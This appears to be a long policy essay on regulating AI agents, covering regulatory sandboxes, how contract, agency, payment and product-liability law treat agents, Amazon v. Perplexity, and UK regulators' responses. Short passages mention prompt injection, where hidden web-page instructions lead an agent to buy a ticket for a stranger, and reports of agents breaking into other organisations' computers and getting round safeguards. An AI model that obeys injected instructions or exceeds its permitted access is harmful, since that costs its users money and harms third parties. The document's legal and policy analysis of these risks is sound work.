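Hellmann and colleagues found their most favourable result among companies that never entered the sandbox. For each quarter from 2015 to 2020, they counted new high-growth start-ups in 23 industries and companies raising capital in 18 of them. Each additional sandbox company in an industry was followed by about 9% more new start-ups two quarters later and about 4% more companies raising capital after a year. This pattern did not appear in the quarters before a company entered, so the FCA does not seem to have simply admitted firms from industries that had just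 boomed.

The proposed explanation is that one firm's agreement with the regulator becomes a guide for others. The UK's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which let the public buy small stakes in start-ups, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify their own understanding through short tutorials and quizzes. Anyone planning a rival platform then knew that the FCA was likely to accept the same method.

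That explanation is believable, but 9% is suspiciously large. The study defines industries by official statistical classes, and 20 of the 46 matched sandbox companies belonged to two of them, computer programming and a general class of IT services. Most start-ups in those classes have nothing to do with finance. One more company testing a payment app seems unlikely to lead to 9% more new software businesses of every kind within six months. The effect was also significant in only some of the quarters examined. I would treat the spillover as plausible but its size as unknown.

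### Allen's objection

Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reviews a decade of these schemes and thinks researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. The evidence suggests that sandboxes help the firms in them, but it doesn't show how they have affected regulation more broadly or whether the resulting products benefit anyone except the firms that made them. She argues that governments should decide whether a sandbox is appropriate before they discuss how to design one, and she calls it "foolhardy" to hurry into generative AI sandboxes that roll back legal protections.

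Allen seems to be right about consumers. None of the results above measure customers' losses, complaints or savings. Nobody has shown that having more start-ups increased competition or lowered prices in this case, though it may have. If anything, Allen is generous to the sandboxes, since Hellmann's team could not confirm even that participants benefited.

Defenders of sandboxes have a better answer to the charge of deregulation, at least in Britain, where participants still need authorisation and the FCA can impose stricter conditions on them than on an ordinary firm. Whether a sandbox adds risk depends on what would have happened without it. If the maker of a product could not otherwise get the licence it needs, the sandbox exposes customers to a risk they would have avoided, and the regulator ought to show what they get in return. If the maker could already lawfully sell the product to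 everyone, a supervised trial with 200 customers can only make things safer, provided the maker waits for the results before selling more widely.

Harm to customers is not especially hard to measure. Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020, and the office running it has published the number of complaints about harm alongside the number of services provided. These figures miss people who never realise they got bad advice, but they are more informative about consumers than fundraising data is.

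### Do regulators learn from them?

The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) covered 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries. The sandboxes differed widely. Tests lasted from two weeks to two years. Most schemes had some form of consumer protection, but the required safeguards varied, as did the staff available to check on them. Some countries opened a sandbox when they had hardly any financial technology firms to use it, and there the cost to the regulator may have outweighed the benefit.

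The survey found early evidence that sandboxes can lead to new rules. However, some of the officials interviewed attributed the new rules to open discussion between regulators and firms, which doesn't require a sandbox. The World Bank thought live tests were most useful where a regulator needed hard evidence to support a policy, or where requirements were unclear, missing or out of proportion to the risk. It also warned that admitting some firms and not others can distort competition, and that in some cases a sandbox prolongs uncertainty about the rules.

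A regulator can learn from a live product without a formal sandbox, as Kenya's central bank did with M-Pesa, a service for sending money by text message. In 2007 the bank wrote to the phone company Safaricom that it had no objection to the launch. Safaricom had to keep customers' money in trust at commercial banks. The central bank watched the service grow and issued detailed rules in 2014, when well over ten million Kenyans were using it. The approach worked because the trust requirement addressed the worst risk, that customers would lose their money, from the start. But the central bank did not cap the number of customers, so closing M-Pesa would have been very hard if it had proved dangerous.

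### AI sandboxes in the EU

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member country to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

A firm and a national authority agree on a plan, and the firm develops or tests its system for a limited time, sometimes on real users. The firm remains liable for any damage it does to other people. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it is exempt from fines under the AI Act, according to the text of Article 57 reproduced by activeMind.legal. It is exempt from fines under other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for those laws were actively involved in the supervision and gave guidance.

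Most countries were not close to having a sandbox ready in August 2025. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites a count from that month in which only Spain had one running and 16 countries had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox admitted 12 systems classed as high-risk under the Act, and by December 2025 the country's AI agency had used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. This is at least some evidence that the regulator learned from the sandbox, and the guidelines can help firms that never took part. Marcelin also warns that companies may seek out the least demanding sandbox.

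EU governments tried to reduce such differences on 4 December 2026, when they agreed common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that these include procedures for stopping harmful tests, arrangements for cross-border tests, and guidance on collecting and analysing results. The principles are only a recommendation, but Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes the Commission's original proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

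The AI Act's sandboxes are for systems that are not yet on the market, so they do little about a product in its interim period unless the developer enters a new system in a sandbox before releasing it. The amended Act also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to open an EU-wide sandbox, but doesn't require it to. This sandbox could admit systems built by the company that developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would cover many of the best-known AI agents.

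### Utah and Texas

Utah created its AI Learning Laboratory in 2024. A company negotiates an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The agreement can reduce penalties, give the company time to fix a violation before being penalized, or waive particular rules. It must specify limits on the number, types and location of users. Under the original law, it could last 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more.

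The first company to sign was ElizaChat, which was developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. In March 2025 Utah passed a law requiring mental-health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and restricting what companies do with users' data. This was quick compared with the FDA's policy on medical software. But ElizaChat had signed only a few months earlier, so legislators probably learned more from the office's talks with clinicians and companies than from any test.

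In January 2026 Utah announced a bolder trial, which allowed Doctronic, a health company, to let its AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval each time. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers and treatments for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The sandbox exposes patients to a risk they would not otherwise face, because the law normally requires a licensed person to prescribe. Allen's demand for evidence therefore applies fully here. Besides counting successful renewals, Utah should find out how often the AI renewed a drug that a doctor would have stopped.

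Texas opened its own sandbox under a law that took effect in January 2026. Companies can test an AI system for up to 36 months without certain state licences or permits, and the attorney general can't penalise them for breaking a rule that the state has waived. The law's core bans, such as the one on AI systems designed to encourage self-harm, still apply. Participants must report every quarter on how the system performs, how they are reducing its risks and what consumers think of it. A test that runs the full term will not finish before 2029.

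### AI Live Testing in the UK

The FCA has added a scheme, AI Live Testing, in which financial firms try out AI applications on the market with help from the regulator and Advai, an AI-testing specialist. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the FCA (2026) named eight firms for the second, including Barclays, UBS and Experian. The second group's tests include agentic payments, in which an AI agent pays for things on a customer's behalf. UK regulators have separately encouraged firms to bring AI agents to them early.

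The FCA says it wants to rely on existing rules and avoid new ones for AI, so participants mainly get advice. The participants also differ from the start-ups in the original sandbox. Barclays has plenty of lawyers and regular contact with its supervisors, and both count against an applicant under the sandbox's condition on need. Including big banks makes sense because a mistake by one of them would reach millions of people, but what the FCA learns from them may not apply to a ten-person company.

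The second group began testing in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. So far, these AI schemes have mostly produced a list of participants, some guidelines and one state law, with no measured effect on the people who use the products.

### Can a sandbox hold an AI agent?

Limits on customers work well for ordinary financial products because they cap the damage. A lender that may serve only 200 people and lend each of them no more than £500 can lose at most £100,000 in loans, and everyone at risk has chosen to take part.

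Suppose 200 people try an AI agent with access to their email, bank accounts and a web browser. The agent can write to thousands of strangers, place orders with shops and change records that other people rely on. A cap on the number of users does not limit how many people outside the trial the agent affects.

Geographic limits have a similar weakness. Utah can require that every user live in Utah, but the agent will still deal with a shop in Ohio and a server in Ireland, and Utah can't waive the laws of either place or federal law. Senator Ted Cruz proposed in September 2025 to let companies apply for waivers from federal rules, but those waivers would not bind states or other countries. In the EU, protection from fines depends on involving the right authorities, which may be hard to identify in advance for a general-purpose agent.

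Time limits stop new actions but don't undo messages already sent or contracts already signed. When the trial ends, someone also has to check that the agent no longer has any passwords or tasks scheduled to run later.

Limits on what the agent may do are more promising. In a trial of agentic payments, a bank could allow each of 200 customers' agents ten payments a day of up to £50, which caps total spending at £100,000 a day. The bank can enforce this in its own payment system, so the cap holds even if the agent misinterprets its instructions or somebody manipulates it. Utah's prescription trial works similarly, since the AI can renew only the drugs on a list. An agent that roams the web is harder to contain, because no single company controls access to everything it can reach. The developer could restrict it to approved websites and require the user to confirm anything irreversible, but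 every restriction makes the trial less like the product people will eventually use.

Small trials also miss rare failures. Suppose 200 people each give an agent five tasks a week for six months, or 26,000 tasks in all. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake once in a million tasks, the trial has about a 97% chance of ending without one. After launch, a million people using it at the same rate would see about five a week. If the trial ended without such a mistake, the firm could conclude with 95% confidence only that they happen less often than about once in 8,700 tasks. Even that assumes that later tasks resemble those in the trial and that the agent stays the same. A firm can easily spend most of a year getting through the FCA's process, and by then the developer may have replaced the model inside the product.

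A trial can still reveal a lot about common failures, such as how often an agent buys the wrong item and whether customers get their money back. The FCA's evaluation would be more useful if it reported these results for agentic payments than if it counted the firms that went on to launch.

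## Which existing legal categories do AI agents fall into?

AI agents have no agreed definition. Some definitions stress how far a system works without supervision, others its ability to act through software tools, and others how long and complicated a task it can finish. These features don't always go together. A program that pays the same bill every month works unsupervised, but the task is trivial. A chatbot may spend an hour on a difficult report without changing anything outside the conversation.

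Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, declined to choose between the definitions. They catalogued 30 widely used products, each of which had to pass four tests:

- It makes consequential decisions without constant input from the user.
- It pursues a broad goal, which in practice meant using tools at least three times in a row without step-by-step instructions.
- It can change things outside the conversation, for example by editing files or filling in forms.
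- It copes with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

At the end of 2025, the 30 products were 13 platforms for automating office work, 12 chat applications and five agents that mainly operate a browser or a device. The researchers rated autonomy from level 1, where the user makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. Many products covered several levels. ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before a purchase, while Perplexity's Comet browser generally worked on its own once given a task. A law that defined agents by their autonomy might therefore cover a product on one setting but not on another.

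Legislators have so far used categories much wider than "AI agent". The EU's AI Act and a recent Californian law both define AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs. That definition covers AI agents along with plenty of other software. Agents also fall under older laws on contracts, payments and products.

### The wrong ticket

Suppose a woman in Chicago asks an AI agent to buy her a ticket to San Jose, California, for less than $400. The agent uses her saved credit card on an airline's website to buy a non-refundable $620 ticket to San José, Costa Rica. She wants her money back from the airline, her bank or the agent's developer.

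If a traveller's AI agent books a flight, the airline will say that she has a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person saw the terms. Under the official commentary, an electronic agent is a tool and the person using it is generally responsible for the results, so the traveller probably owes the fare.

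The drafters mostly had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that later programs might act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

Under the model law, a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as an airline's booking page, can back out of the transaction if the page gave no chance to correct the error. But here the traveller's own software made the error. Even if a court treated that error as hers, most airline sites give a chance to correct it by showing a summary before payment. Her agent clicked through the summary without any human reading it.

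The general law of mistake won't help the buyer much either. A buyer can rarely cancel a contract over their own mistake unless the seller knew or should have known about it, and an airline has no reason to suspect that a customer booking a flight to Costa Rica wanted to go to California.

The outcome is less clear when the agent should have noticed a mistake, for example if the airline had listed the ticket for $6. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered automated crypto trades made at about 250 times the market price. It refused to cancel them. The court based its decision on what the programmer of the successful trading program had known, because the program could only follow his instructions. Nobody writes an AI agent's individual decisions in advance, so a court would have to consider some other person's knowledge.

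The traveller's best hope is a federal rule unrelated to AI. For tickets bought at least a week before departure, airlines must either let customers cancel for free within 24 hours or hold the fare that long without payment. If her airline offers free cancellation and she checks her email that evening, she can cancel for a full refund without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

### Why software is not an agent in agency law

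In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. If the traveller had used a human travel agent who ignored her instructions, she might not be bound by the purchase, unless she had given the airline reason to think the travel agent had authority to make it. The travel agent might also have to compensate whoever lost money.

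Software can't agree to anything, owe anyone loyalty or pay damages, so the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, takes the view that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. A traveller whose software makes a purchase for her is therefore worse off than the principal of a human agent. The purchase binds her as if she had made it herself, and she can't sue the software for disobeying her.

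A customer who uses an AI agent to make a booking could argue that the developer is her legal agent, just as a travel agency that uses software would be. This is more plausible if the developer takes her payment, makes the booking on its own systems and earns a commission than if it only supplies a program that runs in her browser. The developer will probably deny any such relationship in its terms of service and cap what it owes her. Courts have barely begun to consider the argument.

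Businesses have also failed to avoid liability by blaming their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### The bank and the developer

US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it defines unauthorised use as use by another person without actual, implied or apparent authority. If the agent is a tool, no other person used the card. If a court treated the agent like a person, the bank could reply that the traveller had given it the card. Either way, she would probably have to pay even the $220 above her limit.

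The traveller would have a much better case if a criminal had hidden instructions on a web page that made the agent buy a ticket for a stranger. The criminal would then have caused the payment, and she would have received nothing for it. The bank could still object that she had handed over her card details, and it is unclear who would win. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses to it in two of the five browser agents.

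In Britain, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If a traveller in London used an AI agent to buy a plane ticket and approved the final payment screen, she would have little basis for disputing the payment. If she had only told the agent to buy a ticket within a limit and it spent more, a court would have to decide whether her instruction covered the payment. The usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase does not apply to airline tickets.

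A British traveller would have a stronger claim against the developer. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a customer pays for must be fit for its purpose, and a business must provide its services with reasonable care and skill. The developer can't remove these rights in its terms. But the Act doesn't specify how many wrong bookings a reasonably careful agent may make.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, is confident that the common law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, with English courts adapting existing doctrines by analogy, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. For financial loss, its draft statement looked at professional negligence and the law on false statements, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. Neither fits the ticket example well, because the agent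 made a purchase instead of giving advice. Judges may well be able to adapt the law, but only after somebody brings a case, and few people will sue over a plane ticket.

### Data protection

Data protection law governs the handling of the traveller's passport number and card details. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, a "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and is responsible for keeping the data accurate and secure. People arranging their own holidays are exempt. The airline is the controller of its booking records, and the developer is probably the controller of at least the data it stores or uses to improve its product.

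Responsibility is less clear when the agent itself decides to send a passport number to an unfamiliar booking site. The traveller never chose the site, and the developer may not have known it existed.

The traveller is unlikely to recover her fare under data protection law, since a ticket to the wrong city isn't in itself a misuse of personal data. The law would matter more if the agent had read her medical emails to work out her dates and then passed a diagnosis on to the airline.

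### Product liability

Product liability law can make a producer pay for harm from a defective product even if the producer was not careless. Britain's version, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers injuries and some damage to property, but not purely financial losses such as a wasted fare. It is also doubtful whether the Act covers downloaded software.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to the government, opened a consultation on the Act on 8 October 2026. It provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products however a company supplies them, according to its *Product liability* page. Under the proposals, courts could presume a defect where proving one would be exceptionally difficult, unless the producer showed otherwise. That could help users of AI agents a great deal, because they can rarely find out why a model acted as it did. People could also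 claim for psychiatric harm and for lost or corrupted data.

The main proposals don't cover purely financial losses, so the traveller would still get nothing for her ticket. She could have a claim if the agent had deleted her family photographs while tidying her laptop. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

The EU is further ahead. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and member countries must implement it by December 2026, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after that date and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

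### California's AB 316

If the traveller lived in California and sued the developer, the developer could not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) has barred this defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It creates no new right to compensation, so the traveller would still have to show that the developer broke a contract or a duty of care. The developer could still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was at fault, for instance by saying that she had typed only "San Jose".

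The ban also applies to users. If the agent had flooded the airline's website with bookings and the airline sued the traveller, she could not argue in her defence that the software had acted autonomously. The state's federation of labour unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

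AB 316 probably changes little in a simple case like the ticket, because courts already treat software as a tool. It may matter more as agents act with less direction and more often do things nobody told them to do.

### May a shopping agent enter the shop?

A company might not want AI agents on its website at all. Amazon v. Perplexity is the leading American case on whether a customer's permission is enough to give an agent access. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and under a similar California law. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent.

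An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could shut out the company Power Ventures even though users had shared their login details with it (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts, but stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

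On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser loads Amazon's page on the customer's computer. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

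The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Power Ventures, by contrast, had used its own systems to send messages on Facebook. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

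The court ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws on the evidence so far, and it left open claims based on contract or tort. The result could also differ for an agent whose developer has more control over it or whose servers contact the website directly, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). ChatGPT Agent, for example, works in a virtual browser on a hosted computer. Two agents could therefore buy the same ticket for the same customer, and only one developer might face a hacking claim, depending on whose computer ran the browser. That seems a poor test, since the choice of computer makes little difference to the airline or the traveller.

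The court noted that Amazon can still use its terms of service. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers that letting in an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. It also filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

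A customer's permission may satisfy the hacking laws in the western states, at least for an agent like Comet's, but it doesn't override her contract with the website. An airline whose terms ban agents could close the account of a traveller who used one, or claim that she had broken the agreement. Amazon apparently suspended some customers' accounts at first, then changed course, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

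Websites may struggle to enforce such bans because they often can't tell an agent from a person. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied, only seven published stable details that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary browser traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent attached a digital signature to its requests.

### The EU AI Act

The laws above mostly determine who pays after something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires companies to take precautions beforehand, and those precautions depend on how the Act classifies the agent and each company involved.

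An agent usually falls into two of the Act's categories. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes European Commission guidance that an agent contains at least one general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do many different tasks, and normally counts as an AI system because it has an interface. The Act calls the developer of either a model or a system a "provider". The roles in the ticket example would be as follows.

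| Role in the Act | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that developed the underlying model | Give information to firms that build on the model; assess and reduce systemic risks if the model is among the most capable |
| Provider of an AI system | The company that offers the booking agent | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI; meet the full safety requirements if the system is high-risk |
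| Deployer | Nobody, because the Act leaves out personal use; the traveller's employer if she is booking a work trip | Use a high-risk system as instructed and have a person oversee it |

One company can hold several of these roles. But Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the system provider often depends on another company's model.

Most of the Act's demanding requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Booking flights isn't on the list, but a general-purpose agent that books flights could also mark school exams. The Act's text doesn't make clear how much the provider's stated purpose should count in classifying such an agent.

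The Commission proposed an answer in draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. As Gardhouse and colleagues summarise them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and rules out high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer isn't enough if the same material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. On this reading, the traveller's agent could be high-risk because its developer sells it as an assistant for everything, even though booking a flight is not a high-risk use.

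That is a sensible way to stop developers from avoiding the rules with one line in their terms of service. It could also subject a harmless booking to requirements meant for exam marking, though developers can avoid this by actually restricting what the agent does. A law amending the Act has delayed the high-risk requirements, and therefore both effects, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

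A company that makes an agent high-risk by changing its purpose takes over as the agent's provider. Under the amended Act, the original provider must then give that company documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that the system should not be adapted for high-risk use.

### What the AI Act misses

Gardhouse and colleagues concentrate on agents that are high-risk and also use one of the most capable models. Even for these heavily regulated agents, they find several gaps:

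- The Act requires accuracy, consistency and robustness, but many of an agent's tasks have no single correct result. When Anthropic's Claude model ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An accuracy score would not describe that performance very well.
- The Act pays little attention to people who deliberately misuse agents. A voluntary code of practice for model providers demands much more.
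- It doesn't adequately protect personal data when one agent works across somebody's private and professional life.
- It does too little to make sure that agents' benefits are fairly shared and their decisions are fair.
- Its rules on human oversight suit agents badly, because companies design them to work largely without human involvement.

The Act may also be hard to enforce. It relies heavily on standards and codes that industry helps to write, and it divides supervision between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office. Responsibility is spread among companies that each see only part of the system. A model provider can't predict every tool others will connect to its model, and the firm using the finished agent can't inspect the model.

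The criticism about oversight is the most convincing. If a person has to approve every step, the agent saves little time, and if nobody does, a reviewer may not find out about a purchase, such as a ticket to Costa Rica, until the agent has paid for it. The criticism about accuracy is weaker for routine tasks, where a regulator could measure how often an agent books the city, date and price that the customer asked for.

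For ordinary consumers, though, the bigger gap may be the Act's scope. Its accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems, so a developer that limits its agent to booking travel would probably have no duty under the Act to make it book accurately.

### Which problems of fit apply?

The main problems for AI agents are overlapping legal categories and duties that make little sense for them.

Overlap between categories is often harmless, because contract law and data protection law deal with different risks. It becomes a problem when two categories make different people responsible for the same act. If an AI agent makes a purchase for a traveller, treating the agent as a tool makes the traveller responsible, but a court that treated the developer as a travel agency might make the developer pay.

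The poor match between categories and duties is a more serious problem, most clearly for human oversight. The model law on electronic transactions has a milder version of it. A chance to correct an error before paying protects a person who reads the page, but not someone whose software clicks through it.

True gaps are rarer. The most important is that nobody can be held accountable under agency law when software acts against its user's instructions. The gap is narrow, and it gives little support to a company's claim that its agent is too new for existing law to cover.

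## What have regulators done about AI agents so far?

By December 2026 governments on four continents had responded to AI agents, but hardly any had written a binding rule for them. British regulators mostly told firms that existing law applies. Singapore published a voluntary framework, and the United States began work on technical standards. After agents from several large developers got into other organisations' computers, California sued one of those developers. The US government also used export controls to take two AI models off the market for almost three weeks.

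### Four British regulators and one shopping assistant

Four UK regulators coordinate their work on technology through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They are the FCA; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law; the Information Commission (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October they published a joint DRCF statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to "personal AI agents", which carry out tasks for consumers. It also describes each regulator's current work and how the four will keep working together as more people use these agents.

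On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers, setting out what they expect of firms that bring these products to market (DRCF, 2026). They complained that firms' engagement had "not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore thinks the regulators are ahead of the government, which has published no position on agents that use public services on people's behalf. An agent that fills in a benefit claim wrongly could do more damage than one that buys the wrong shoes, and consumer law would be little help.

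The first big test for regulators came on 24 November, when Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain. Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds, book travel and shop online, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). Meta says Muse asks for approval before buying anything or sending an email, and can't see passwords or payment details.

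Meta had told the CMA about the launch in advance, and the two spent several weeks discussing it. Meta then changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers, the CMA (2026) announced on launch day. The CMA expects the following of any firm that supplies a personal agent:

- It must tell people about the agent's risks and limits when they sign up, and again when they need to know.
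- It must let them easily control what the agent can access and how much it may do alone.
- Its terms must match its advertising and hold no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The CMA bases all of this advice on existing general duties to treat customers fairly and not to mislead them. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which gives the advice strong backing. It also set up an online form, shared with the other regulators, where people can report what happened when they used Muse or another agent. The form is a cheap way to find out about harm, and the FAA had nothing like it for the businesses it exempted.

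The CMA acted unusually fast. Meta changed its terms before its first British customer signed up, whereas the FDA took nine years to impose any duties on ordinary e-cigarettes. But the CMA did not say which terms Meta changed, so neither a rival planning a similar product nor a customer can learn much from the episode. Álvarez Ugarte found this weakness in regulation by private pressure.

### When does an agent need a financial licence?

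The FCA set out its expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), it is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. Firms have to look at what their agents do. A company whose agent provides payment services, promotes financial products, brokers credit or gives financial advice may need FCA authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. Uber used much the same description of itself as a defence in California and Barcelona.

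This is an activity-based rule. A firm that carries on a regulated activity in Britain without authorisation commits a crime, and its customers may not be bound by their contracts.

The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent than to an ordinary firm. Unlike an insurance broker, which chooses its business, the company behind an agent may start carrying on a regulated activity because of what a customer typed. If a customer asks Muse when her car insurance runs out, the company probably doesn't need a licence. If she asks it to find a better policy and buy it, the agent may be arranging insurance, which normally requires authorisation. The FCA acknowledges that these questions can be complex and that a product may need authorisation later even if it didn't at launch. In practice, a developer can get authorised, block the request, or hand the customer over to a firm that is already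 authorised.

Customers may soon send agents to deal with their banks and insurers. The FCA wants these firms to work out how they would recognise an agent, how they would know what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer would get help if something went wrong. It also asks them to consider whether to accept any payments instructed by an agent. Each bank can decide for itself, so the same agent might be able to pay from an account at one bank but not at another.

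A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplied the AI. The firm must also follow the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule that requires it to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A technology company outside the regulatory boundary doesn't owe that duty, even if its agent made the mistake.

The FCA can't move the boundary, because Parliament sets it. In July, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules. The November page sets out expectations and promises a "policy sprint" with firms and policymakers, but contains no new rules. About a week later, the FCA added that agents need clear limits to protect consumers and described good and poor practice, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)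 explains that some of the FCA's examples come from AI Live Testing, so the regulator has begun to use its trials in its advice.

### Thirty questions about personal data

On 8 October the ICO announced that ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. Heaton (2026) writes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO had also contacted several developers about agents, after reports of agents getting round safeguards. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

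The same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. In the 37-page document, the ICO gives its current reading of the law under six themes and asks firms how they cope with it. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 separate requests.

| Theme | Requests | One thing the ICO wants to see |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | Logs that record which agent did what and that nobody can alter unnoticed |
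| Transparency | 8 | Summaries after each task of what the agent did and whose data it used |
| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell deployers so that each knows its legal role |
| Automated decisions | 5 | How logs help when a decision passes through several stages |
| Fairness and purpose | 3 | Real cases where a firm checked whether it could use data for a new purpose |
| Lawful processing | 4 | How firms justify using personal data to train models that direct other agents |

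The ICO also asks whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or prevented anyone's use of agents. The answer would be useful well beyond Britain, since people on both sides of the argument about unclear rules tend to rely on anecdotes. But firms that want looser rules have a reason to say yes, so the ICO should ask them which project was affected and when.

The document is not binding. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO is already developing and will take into account when it enforces the law. This is close to what Cortez recommends, in that informal views come first and something firmer follows, but the code does not have a date yet.

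In Heaton's reading, when a business sets up an agent to email customers and update their records, that business, rather than the company that built the agent, is mostly responsible for what happens to the data. This gives the business a reason to be careful, but it may have only ten employees and no way to examine the model. The ICO's question about what developers should tell deployers is therefore probably the most important of the 30, though a checklist of disclosures will only help if somebody makes developers follow it.

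### Singapore's framework and American standards

Singapore was the first government to publish detailed advice on agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and speaks mainly to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. It asks them to do four things:

- Choose suitable tasks and limit the agent in advance. An agent that can only read a database is less dangerous than one that can change it, and a reversible action is less dangerous than an irreversible one.
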